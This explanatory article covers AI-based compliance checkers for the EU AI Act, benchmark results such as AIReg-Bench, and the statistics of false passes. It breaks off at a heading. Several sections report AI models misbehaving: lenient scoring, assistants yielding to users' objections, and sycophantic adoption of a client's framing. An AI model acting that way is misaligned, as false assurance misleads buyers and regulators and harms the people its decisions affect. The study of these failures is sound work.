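# AI-generated compliance assessments and false assurance in AI governance

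## What a compliance assessment is and how AI produces one

A compliance assessment is a reasoned judgment about which legal duties apply to an AI system or its owner and whether the owner meets them. Companies that build or use AI need these assessments because governments have begun to regulate it, most comprehensively the European Union with its AI Act of 2024. Lawyers, consultants and in-house staff used to do all of this work, but software now does part of it and sometimes all of it. Software that takes in questionnaire answers, a conversation, documents or test results and returns an assessment is called a compliance checker. Many checkers only apply fixed rules that people wrote by hand, while some use a language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text and can draft fluent legal analysis.

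The people who rely on an assessment often did not commission it. A customer may read it before buying, a board before approving a launch, or a regulator when opening a file. An assessment gives false assurance when it creates confidence that its evidence does not support. The worst case is a false pass, in which the assessment reports that a company is compliant when it is in breach. People disagree about how serious this problem is for automated tools. Some think the tools are accurate enough to bring decent assessment to firms that could never afford a lawyer, while others think they mislead their users. Still others think the software matters less than the market, in which the assessed party pays for the verdict.

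### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as most emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk systems are legal but have the strictest duties. Some other systems, such as customer-service chatbots, have mainly transparency duties, and spam filters have almost no duties at all. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

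A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Or it can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, credit scoring and employment.

Duties also depend on the company's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider.

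### The steps, followed through one case

Suppose a company sells software in the EU that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) uses a CV-screening provider as one of its six test cases. It is a good test case because the law on it is fairly clear but the facts are not.

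The assessor starts with the facts. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the assessor establishes whether the product is an AI system under the Act, and what purpose its provider intends for it, before considering risk. Intended purpose includes what the provider promises in its sales material, so a brochure that offers recruiters their "top five candidates" is evidence of that purpose. The assessor also needs to know where the training data came from, who the customers are, and when the company first sold the product.

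The next step is to determine the company's role. Here the company is the provider, and an employer that buys the software is a deployer. An employer that puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it becomes a provider, and the original supplier must then give it technical documentation, information on known failures and access for testing.

Finding the rules that apply to a product means working out where it falls in the Act. Annex III, point 4(a), covers systems for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes CV ranking as high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not materially influence the outcome, and the Commission's examples include a tool that only recognises the information in CVs and files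 it in a searchable database. The two products may share most of their code, and adding a "best match" score to the database would probably make it high-risk.

Once the system counts as high-risk, it must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The right-hand column below is an illustration for the CV tool, not statutory wording.

| Article | Subject | What an assessor would want to see |
|---|---|---|
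| 9 | Risk management | A record of foreseeable harms, such as marking down career gaps, and the company's response to each |
| 10 | Data governance | The origin of the training CVs, and tests for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file from which an authority could judge compliance |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| 13 | Transparency for deployers | Instructions that tell employers what the tool does badly |
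| 14 | Human oversight | A workable way for recruiters to question and override a ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measured error rates, and tests with manipulated CVs |

Applying these rules is the hard part. An assessor can easily establish whether the company has a technical file, but whether its bias testing was adequate depends on the data, the tests, and a legal standard that leaves room for argument.

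The assessor then states a conclusion. A careful assessor might conclude that this company's product is high-risk, that the company is its provider, that the logs and instructions look sufficient, and that compliance with Article 10 remains open because nobody has produced evidence of bias testing. A label such as "compliant" or "85% ready" would be much less useful.

### When the duties apply, and who checks them

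The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include the CV tool, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most of the remainder since 2 August 2026.

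The Omnibus also rewrote a transitional clause, Article 111(2), that could decide the example. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first copy of that type and model was sold. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027 and never redesigns the product, copies sold in 2029 are also exempt, but a significant redesign in 2028 would make all the duties apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant redesign. An assessor who doesn't ask about the date of first sale can therefore reach the wrong answer despite reading every other provision correctly.

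The main reason for the delay was a lack of standards. Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one such standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A company assessing itself today has few official criteria for judging, for example, whether its system is accurate enough.

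Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the Act's formal procedure for showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements. This is narrower than a compliance assessment because it assumes the system is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment systems (point 4), do the assessment themselves, with no outsider required. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design and development process matches that documentation.

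Outside examiners, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly assess biometric systems and AI in Annex I products. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. AI in Annex I products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often requires an independent body. The Commission can extend outside examination to the other Annex III uses by a further legal act. The Omnibus changed the paragraph on products but not the self-assessment rule for employment.

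### The tools

Tao and colleagues found 45 candidate checkers for the AI Act and studied 12 that were public, popular and up to date with the final text. Six were branching questionnaires, in which each answer determines the next question. The CV company would select "employment", then "recruitment", and get a high-risk result with a list of duties. Two were fixed questionnaires, with the same questions in the same order for every user.

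Two more were conversational assistants, which let the user describe the product in ordinary language and reply the same way. These were the only checkers in the sample with AI-based functions, and one of them largely followed a script. Most of the checkers in this group therefore cannot hallucinate. Their errors come from badly drafted rules or users' mistaken answers, and Tao and colleagues found many opportunities for both.

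The remaining two analysed evidence. One converts a model's scores on technical tests into scores against the Act's principles, and the other compares a model's documentation with a checklist drawn from the legal text. Tao and colleagues classify neither as using a language model, but other document analysers do use one. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes one that feeds datasets and project documents to OpenAI's GPT-4 along with relevant portions of the Act. In the paper's own benchmark, a language model receives a system description, one article of the Act and an excerpt of technical documentation, and is asked for a compliance score from 1 to 5 with reasons. The paper notes that human assessors may also draw on source code and staff interviews.

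Agents that gather evidence are a newer type and were not among the 12. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with access to other software. For the CV company, it might open the code repository, look for the logging that Article 12 requires, pull the latest bias test from a shared drive, and write up what it found. The assessment then draws on more than the company's description of itself, but the result also depends on where the model looks.

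A language model writes a fragment of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of the text so far. Without further help, any of these tools that uses one for legal questions answers from patterns the model learned in training, which may be out of date. Retrieval adds a search of the Act and related guidance. Software splits these documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with those passages available, usually including citations.

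The search may miss the passage that matters. A question about duties for CV screening resembles the text of Annex III much more than that of Article 111(2), which never mentions recruitment. The collection may also contain outdated law. Tao and colleagues' paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date for most remaining obligations, and the Commission's page on Article 43 carries a notice that its text does not yet reflect the Omnibus. A checker could accurately quote and cite either source and still be wrong. Some official pages also contain errors. The Commission's employment examples attribute the exception for narrow procedural tasks to point (a) of Article 6(3) in some places and to point (d) in another.

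Even with good retrieval, the model can make errors when it writes its answer. Because it composes the text rather than copying it from the sources, it may drop a condition from a rule or attach a citation to a claim that the cited passage does not support. It can also cite something that does not exist, and the invented citation can look the same as a real one because citations have a regular form that is easy to predict.

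### Assurance

An employer that buys the CV tool can check very little of this for itself. It needs assurance, meaning grounds that let someone other than the assessed party rely on a claim. How much assurance an assessment provides depends partly on who carries it out. In a first-party assessment, the company judges itself, as Article 43 allows here. In a second-party assessment, the judge is someone with a stake in the company's performance, typically a customer. For example, the employer's procurement team might ask to see the bias tests. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both. If the CV company runs a compliance checker and supplies the answers, the assessment is first-party, even if an outside vendor made the checker.

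How much assurance an assessment provides also depends on how thoroughly the assessor looked. Accountants distinguish two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and requires enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's controls worked effectively over the past year. Limited assurance requires less work and leads to a negative conclusion, that nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest the claim is wrong. A lay reader may not notice the difference, and a negative conclusion is weak evidence if the assessor did little checking.

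Suppliers of business software often offer a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as assurance. A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. Certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates after auditing an organisation against an international standard for managing AI work. Both can provide real third-party assurance about the supplier's controls and management, but neither contains a finding on whether the CV ranking meets Article 10 or Article 15, and neither brings the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A supplier that presents them as proof of compliance with the AI Act is doing a form of what critics call audit-washing, which means using a weak, narrow or dependent audit to appear accountable.

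## The case for letting AI assess compliance

The case for automated assessment starts with the cost of manual assessment. Marino and colleagues, whose benchmark is the main test of the idea, write that an assessment under the AI Act can take two and a half days, cost €7,500 per system and account for up to 17% of an AI project's expense. These figures are old and cover less than they seem to.

### What the cost estimates measure

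The figures of two and a half days and €7,500 come from the same estimate, in the impact assessment that accompanied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Marino and colleagues cite the impact assessment for the days. For the price, they cite Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (August 2021), which draws on it. The Commission expected an outside examiner to spend between one and two and a half days reviewing the documentation for one product, at a cost of €3,000 to €7,500, so both figures are the top of their ranges. The estimate covers only a notified body's review of the documentation, and most Annex III providers, including the CV company, don't need a notified body.

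The 17% comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies carried out in late 2020. They estimated that meeting five requirements, such as those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, would cost €29,277 a year for an AI system worth €170,000, or 17% of its value. The estimate covers the cost of complying but excludes the final assessment of whether the company has complied. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) added that the figure applies in full only to a company that does none of the required work already.

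The same researchers estimated that outside certification would cost €23,000 per system. About €4,800 of that was for the company's own paperwork, and the rest was for 49 hours of review, testing and audit. Actual prices may be higher. BSI (2025), a British certification body, lists a fee of €2,390 a day for auditing a provider's quality management system, compared with the €1,000 to €2,000 the Commission had assumed.

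A compliance checker can cheaply work out which duties apply to a company and compare its documents with them, but it can't save the company most of the compliance costs in the CEPS research. The largest is for a quality management system, which software that reads documents does not build. Setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 if a company has none, and maintaining it costs about €71,400 a year.

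### Firms that might otherwise get no assessment

Legal advice is a small cost for a large company, which can spread it over many products and usually has lawyers on staff. A firm with a single product has to buy the same advice for that product alone. The Commission's impact assessment put the average annual value added of a European firm with fewer than ten employees at €69,000, so even a €7,500 review would take more than a tenth of it. If such a firm can't pay for a review, the realistic alternative to an automated assessment is a founder's guess or no assessment at all.

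The number of firms in that position is hard to estimate. During the Commission's consultation before the Act, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that small firms without the time or resources for a conformity assessment would avoid high-risk products or launch them elsewhere. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it made this forecast before the rules were final.

The Commission has accepted enough of the access argument to offer its own compliance checker on the public information platform that the Act requires. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*, a law firm's note, dates the platform's launch to October 2025 and describes the checker as an interactive questionnaire that gives indicative assessments. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* gives the aim as helping people determine whether they have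 legal obligations and understand what to do next. The checker's own page, the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, labels it a beta version and asks users for feedback. The Dutch government is more confident, telling organisations through NL Digital Government that the platform's tools help them apply the rules correctly.

These are modest claims, since a questionnaire offers no opinion on whether, for example, the CV company's bias testing was good enough.

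*TESSA* (2026) describes a customised version of ChatGPT that guides small and medium-sized firms through the Act. Its developers had people rate the answers for legal alignment, clarity, suitability for governance and risk of hallucination. A postdoctoral researcher reviewed a preliminary assessment made with a language model's help, and a lawyer with more than five years' practice in AI and data protection then independently validated the legal interpretations. Reviewers may anchor on the model's draft, which is a weakness, but few small firms could afford that lawyer's opinion on their own questions.

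Software can also check more often than people can. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) presents a pipeline that turns the Act's technical requirements into automatic tests. One of its case studies is an advisory chatbot that human auditors examined every quarter, and the pipeline found all eight issues that the manual audit had confirmed. One issue was that the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risk. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The first rebuild was detected by a simple comparison of digital fingerprints, but nobody updated the company's own fact sheet. A quarterly audit could have missed the change for months.

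This is good evidence that automation can catch undocumented changes early. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because it concerns one system and the score counts only issues the auditors had already found. The software could get a perfect score and still miss problems that the auditors also missed.

### How AIReg-Bench works

AIReg-Bench, a benchmark by Marino and colleagues, tests whether a language model can judge compliance itself. They found almost no real technical documentation in public, and paying experts to write it would have cost too much, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to generate 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems.

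The model first wrote short descriptions of systems for eight uses: traffic safety, gas delivery, education, exam proctoring, hiring, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Given a description and one article of the Act, it then planned how the system might breach that article. The articles covered risk management (Article 9), data (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14) and accuracy (15). Finally, it wrote the excerpt that a provider might hand to an assessor. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach, and told the model to keep the breaches subtle.

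Six people then marked the excerpts, three to each. They were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, and all listed regulation as a specialism. Each gave a score from 1 (very low probability of compliance with the article) to 5 (very high), with written reasons. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and 77% of those ratings were 4 or 5.

Ten language models received the same material and nearly the same instructions. The human markers could look things up, but the models had only what the researchers gave them. The researchers used several measures to compare each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

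- **Weighted kappa** measures agreement after allowing for luck. Square the gap between the model's score and the median on each excerpt, and take the average. Then work out what that average would be if someone shuffled the model's scores among the excerpts at random. Kappa is one minus the first number divided by the second, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Because of the squaring, a miss of four points counts sixteen times as much as a miss of one.
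- **Rank correlation** compares only the order. A model that puts the excerpts in the same order as the experts, from least to most compliant, gets a high value even if all its scores are a point too generous.
- **Bias** is the average of the model's score minus the experts'. A positive number means the model is lenient.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Scored above the median expert | Scored below |
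|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
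| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

### Good agreement and lenient models

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median expert exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and came within one point on all but seven. When it missed, it was usually too strict, which is safer if the worst outcome is a false pass. GPT-5 was about as good, with a slightly smaller average error.

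The choice of model matters a great deal, though. Five of the ten models tended to be lenient, and o3 mini scored above the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on only 1.7%. Its rank correlation was still 0.798, so it could largely tell better excerpts from worse ones but scored most of them too high. Customers of a checker built on such a model would see inflated scores with plausible explanations.

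Telling GPT-4o to be tougher reduced its bias but made its scores less accurate overall. The standard instructions asked for objective scores that were "rigorous but fair". When Marino and colleagues asked for "harsh" and critical scores instead, GPT-4o's bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722, its rank correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.791, and its average error grew. Lowering every score by the same amount would have left their order nearly unchanged, but GPT-4o became harsher in the wrong places.

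Two further experiments are useful for designing a checker. When the researchers withheld the text of the relevant article, GPT-4o's kappa dropped to 0.654, so giving a model the text of the law helps a lot. Specialised legal training helped less than one might expect. Saul-54B-Instruct, the larger of two open models trained on legal material, reached 0.596, below the weakest of the ten general models. Both Saul models are fairly small, so their results are weak evidence of how the same training would affect a stronger one.

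The test is also easier than a real assessment. Every system in it is high-risk by design, so a model never has to work out the classification, the company's role or the date of first sale. Each excerpt concerns one article, whereas a real provider has to comply with all of them together. Real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and sometimes regulators, which the benchmark reduces to a single reading.

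A less visible limit comes from the instructions for writing the breaches. Marino and colleagues ruled out breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, because they wanted the fault to be in the system itself. This makes the test cleaner, but it also means the fictional company always describes its own failing honestly. A real company that never tested for bias may leave the subject out. The researchers call the benchmark a starting point, not proof that models are ready for legal practice, and they warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favorable assessment from the model.

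### Imperfect experts as the baseline

The human scores are themselves unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among markers (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two markers, one much harsher than the rest (bias −0.917) and one more lenient (+0.600). Without them alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept the two markers' scores to avoid discarding data after seeing it.

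The markers disagreed most about a credit-scoring system's risk management, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that also scored it 1 would have been four points off. Markers also disagreed more than usual about Articles 10 and 15, which require judging whether data and accuracy are good enough. This is unsurprising, since no court has interpreted these articles and the technical standards are mostly unfinished.

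Sceptics can fairly object that a model can agree with an unreliable median and still be wrong. Defenders reply that a company hiring a human assessor faces the same unreliability, since the harshest of these markers might fail a file that the most lenient would pass. They therefore ask whether a model is a worse assessor than the next available person.

Gemini's agreement score of 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 don't show whether a model can stand in for a human marker. The first measures Gemini's agreement with the experts' median score, which smooths out individual quirks, and the second measures the experts' agreement with each other. Marino and colleagues ran a better comparison, the alternative annotator test. It removes one human marker, checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining markers, and repeats this for each human in turn. On 60 excerpts with three markers,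 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three people, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two of the three, and the other seven models for none.

For the narrow task tested, the defenders have the stronger argument. The best model of 2025 could stand in for a legally trained marker assessing one excerpt against one article. The researchers wanted these markers to be specialists in the AI Act but found very few who were willing and able to do the work, so they widened the pool to include people with general legal training and trained them on the relevant articles. Matching this group is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that a model matches an experienced AI Act lawyer. The result is more relevant to a small firm, which probably wouldn't hire that lawyer anyway.

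### Newer models and newer tests

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and no published study seems to have rerun AIReg-Bench on the much stronger models released since. When Tao and colleagues reviewed related work in September 2026, they named no other benchmark that has models judge compliance from technical documentation.

Newer models probably do better, and the lenient scoring may have shrunk, but the benchmark may not show much of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the median, and a stronger model that departed from the median could be making a mistake or could have read Article 9 more carefully than the markers did. Telling these apart would require better human answers, from specialists who discuss their disagreements, and preferably real files.

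The newer benchmarks test other parts of compliance assessment. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) uses scenarios written by a language model to test whether systems can identify a product's risk level and answer questions about the Act. Some scenarios, such as a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, could be classed as either high-risk or prohibited, and the paper attributes this partly to ambiguity in the law. *ContextLens* (2026) includes 600 cases under the Act, each labelled as permitted, prohibited or outside the Act's scope.

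The method in *ContextLens* also supports a more limited use of AI. A language model answers the individual questions of a compliance questionnaire, and ordinary code, not the model, follows those answers through the branches to a compliance result that quotes the relevant articles. A reviewer can then see which answer led to the result and correct it, which is much harder when a model writes the whole opinion at once.

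A strong model does not guarantee a good product. Virgolin and Haszprunar (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the Act to five specialist assistants and three general-purpose ones. Only two of the specialist assistants consistently beat the general-purpose ones.

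## The case that automated assessments mislead

A sceptic can accept that the best models match a legally trained marker on short excerpts and still distrust the tools because of the errors that remain. A wrong pass does more damage than a wrong warning, and the people best placed to notice the mistake are usually happy with the result.

### False passes and false alarms

Suppose a checker wrongly tells a company that its searchable CV database is high-risk. The company faces unexpected duties, so it has every reason to question the result, and a lawyer can correct it fairly cheaply. Suppose instead that the checker wrongly tells the CV-ranking company that its product is not high-risk. The founder hoped for that answer, so she doesn't question it. She pastes it into a customer's procurement form, the board reads it in a launch paper, and the finance team cuts the budget for bias testing.

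Tao and colleagues also warn that a wrong risk label can affect what developers document, which safeguards managers fund and what evidence the organisation keeps. The error then becomes harder to find, because a company that thinks it has no logging duty may keep no logs for an auditor to read. Tao and colleagues studied the checkers and their reports, not the companies that used them, so their paper doesn't show how often this happens. But at least one of the 12 checkers gets a lot of traffic, with an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

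The reports are often cautious. Across 48 reports from eight questionnaires, an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "likely". But a yes/no box on a procurement form can't record that uncertainty.

Common accuracy scores also don't reflect the difference in harm between a false pass and a false alarm. Marino and colleagues converted their five-point scores to pass or fail and gave each model an F1 score, which counts both errors equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.913, but a buyer can't tell from that score which error the model tends to make.

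### How a wrong pass arises

Tao and colleagues name three threats: unreliable guidance in ordinary use, favourable framing of the inputs, and exposure of confidential material.

Automated compliance checkers can mislead even in ordinary use. Tao and colleagues did not see any checker test whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a result, so a user who misunderstands "biometric identification" may get a result that does not apply to their product. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns its use for law enforcement in public places. To continue, a private company had to inaccurately tick "none of the practices mentioned". In another test, a customised version of ChatGPT classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. Both errors were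 too strict, so they are evidence that the tools are unreliable, but not that they tend to pass systems too easily.

Better tools may also get less scrutiny. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe an "accuracy paradox" in which more accurate output gives users false certainty and they stop checking it. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and they don't conclude that less accurate tools would be safer.

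A user who wants a passing assessment can leave out facts, describe the product vaguely or keep arguing with a chatbot. Tao and colleagues show one conversation in which the assistant classified a system as prohibited, then changed the classification to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer was correct, but an assistant that gives way to objections could just as easily change a correct answer to a wrong one.

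Honest users frame things favourably too, because they believe their own account. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this, using 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one giving the client's view and the other the court's findings. A language model played the client, using the first version. The model under test interviewed the client for up to ten turns and wrote a legal memo, which a panel of models marked using both versions.

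The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in its memo. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but scored zero on the legal issues, because it adopted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first establishing whether the bonus had any contractual basis. The interview supported every claim in that memo, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

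The clients were simulated and the disputes were not about AI regulation, so the results may not transfer fully. However, the models did worse with clients who were deferential or said little than with clients who argued. That is a problem for the access argument, because a founder who can't afford a lawyer may well not know which facts matter.

Experiments outside law support the same conclusion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models which judged someone's conduct wrong in an independent evaluation often withheld that judgment when replying to that person. In *SWAY* (2026), all six models agreed more with a moral judgment when the wording nudged them towards it, although the effect was four times as large for the most susceptible model as for the least.

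A good assessment needs confidential material, such as system descriptions and internal documents, and checkers don't always explain how they store or reuse it. Five of the 12 required registration, which can link a description of a product's weaknesses to a named company. A company that fears a leak may describe its product vaguely, which makes the assessment less reliable.

### What a pass is worth

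A customer who sees a pass wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. That depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of assessed systems that are in breach, s the share of those breaches that the tool catches, and c the share of compliant systems that it passes. Then (1 − s)p of all systems are in breach and pass anyway, while c(1 − p) are compliant and pass. The chance that a passed system is in breach is the first group as a share of both:

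(1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + c(1 − p)]

If 40% of systems are in breach (p = 0.4), and a tool catches 80% of breaches (s = 0.8) and passes 90% of compliant systems (c = 0.9), then out of 1,000 systems it passes 80 of the 400 in breach and 540 of the 600 that comply. So 80 of the 620 passes are wrong, or 12.9%. If the tool catches only half of the breaches, 200 of 740 passes are wrong, or 27%. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the calculations that follow. Nobody can yet measure p for the high-risk duties, which don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

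| Share of systems in breach (p) | Wrong passes if the tool catches 80% of breaches | Wrong passes if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| 70% | 34.1% | 56.5% |

The same tool can therefore be fairly trustworthy in one group of companies and poor in another. Even if a vendor truthfully advertises that its tool catches 80% of breaches, a customer can't interpret a pass without knowing c and roughly how common breaches are. A tool that passed 90% of systems whether or not they complied would leave a 40% chance of breach unchanged.

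### Many findings behind one verdict

The formula treats an assessment as a single judgment, but a verdict on the CV tool depends on many: the company's role, the Annex III category, the exemption, the date of first sale, and each article. If each of ten findings is 90% reliable, all ten are correct only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To get all ten right 90% of the time, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

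This assumes that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster. A model that mistakes the provider for a deployer will get several duties wrong at once. Clustering raises the chance of a flawless assessment, up to 90% if the errors always occur together, but it also means that a flawed assessment contains more errors. Errors also differ in importance. A mistake about logging may leave the rest of the report usable, while a wrong classification undermines everything after it.

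### Trying until it passes

A company can run a checker as often as it likes. If a system in breach has a 20% chance of passing on each try, five independent tries give it a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Suppose every company in the earlier example tries up to five times, and customers see only the pass, not the failed attempts. Nearly all the compliant systems now pass, but so do about two-thirds of those in breach, and the chance that a system that passes is in breach rises from 12.9% to 31%.

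Repeating the same question is less effective than this suggests, because the tries are not independent. *TESSA*'s developers put 100 questions to it and to ordinary ChatGPT three times each, and the answers scored 0.969 and 0.976 out of 1 for consistency. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) tested models on EU battery and product rules, and most gave exactly the same output each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, gave a structurally different output in about a quarter of runs when the prompt was moderately vague. If a tool's answer never changes, a 20% chance of a pass is still 20% after five tries.

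AI models' answers to borderline legal questions are less stable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 American appeal cases in which the judges had split, asking each question 20 times with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These models are now old, and split decisions are unusually hard, but whether a company's bias testing was adequate can be just as arguable. A determined user would also reword the description between attempts, which makes the answers more independent of each other and lets the user steer them.

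An automated assessment can reach the same verdict every time and still be unsound. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models judge whether two simulated HR applications followed their instructions. Repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but the stated reasons varied. On tasks such as counting words, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common reason, because the models reported different numbers.

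A second opinion from another model also helps less when the two models make the same mistakes. If two tools each miss 20% of breaches, 4% get past both when their errors are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Compliance advice may have the same problem. In the evaluation of *TESSA*, a preliminary review with a language model's help rated 90% of the answers as matching the expected ones, while a lawyer rated 71%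 as matching.

### When each side is right

The best reply to the sceptics is that a firm with no assessment may be worse off. In the main example, 40% of all firms are in breach, compared with 12.9% of those that pass, and the tool warns 320 of the 400 firms in breach. The benefit depends on how firms respond. Suppose that half of the warned firms fix the problem and that every firm with a pass stops looking for one. The tool then ends 160 of the 400 breaches, or 40%. It does harm if more than 40% of the firms in breach would have found and fixed the problem without it, and good if fewer would have.

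That share is probably small for a five-person firm that can't pay for advice, so the defenders are right about such a firm, at least while it treats the result as private guidance. The sceptics are right about a company that cancels a competent legal review because a checker gave it a pass, and about a customer who would have asked for the bias tests but accepts the pass instead.

Defenders can also point out that developers could tune a tool to flag more firms, though this would cause more false alarms. If tuning raised s to 0.95 and lowered c to 0.6, only 5.3% of passes would be wrong, but 240 of the 600 compliant firms would get a false alarm. Users who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings. In the tests by Marino and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to be harsh also made it less accurate overall. For a model that ranks files well but scores them generously, a stricter pass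 mark is probably a better fix.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the level of assurance needed depends partly on the cost of the audit and the cost of errors. Suppose a full review costs €7,500 and would catch any breach. If 12.9% of passes are wrong, a company saves money by skipping the review only when a missed breach would cost it less than about €58,000. If 27% are wrong, the threshold falls to about €28,000. A company with a spam filter can reasonably rely on the pass, but one whose product ranks thousands of job applicants probably can't. The company's calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants whom the product wrongly marks down.

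## The case that the paid assurance market is the weak point

Even if a compliance checker never made a mistake, the CV company could ask it only about the logging duty, give it data from one good quarter, and keep a disappointing answer private. Everything in the report would be true, but it could still give a customer false assurance. People who take this view expect better models to help little, because they think the problem starts with the party that orders and pays for the assessment.

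### The audit-washing argument

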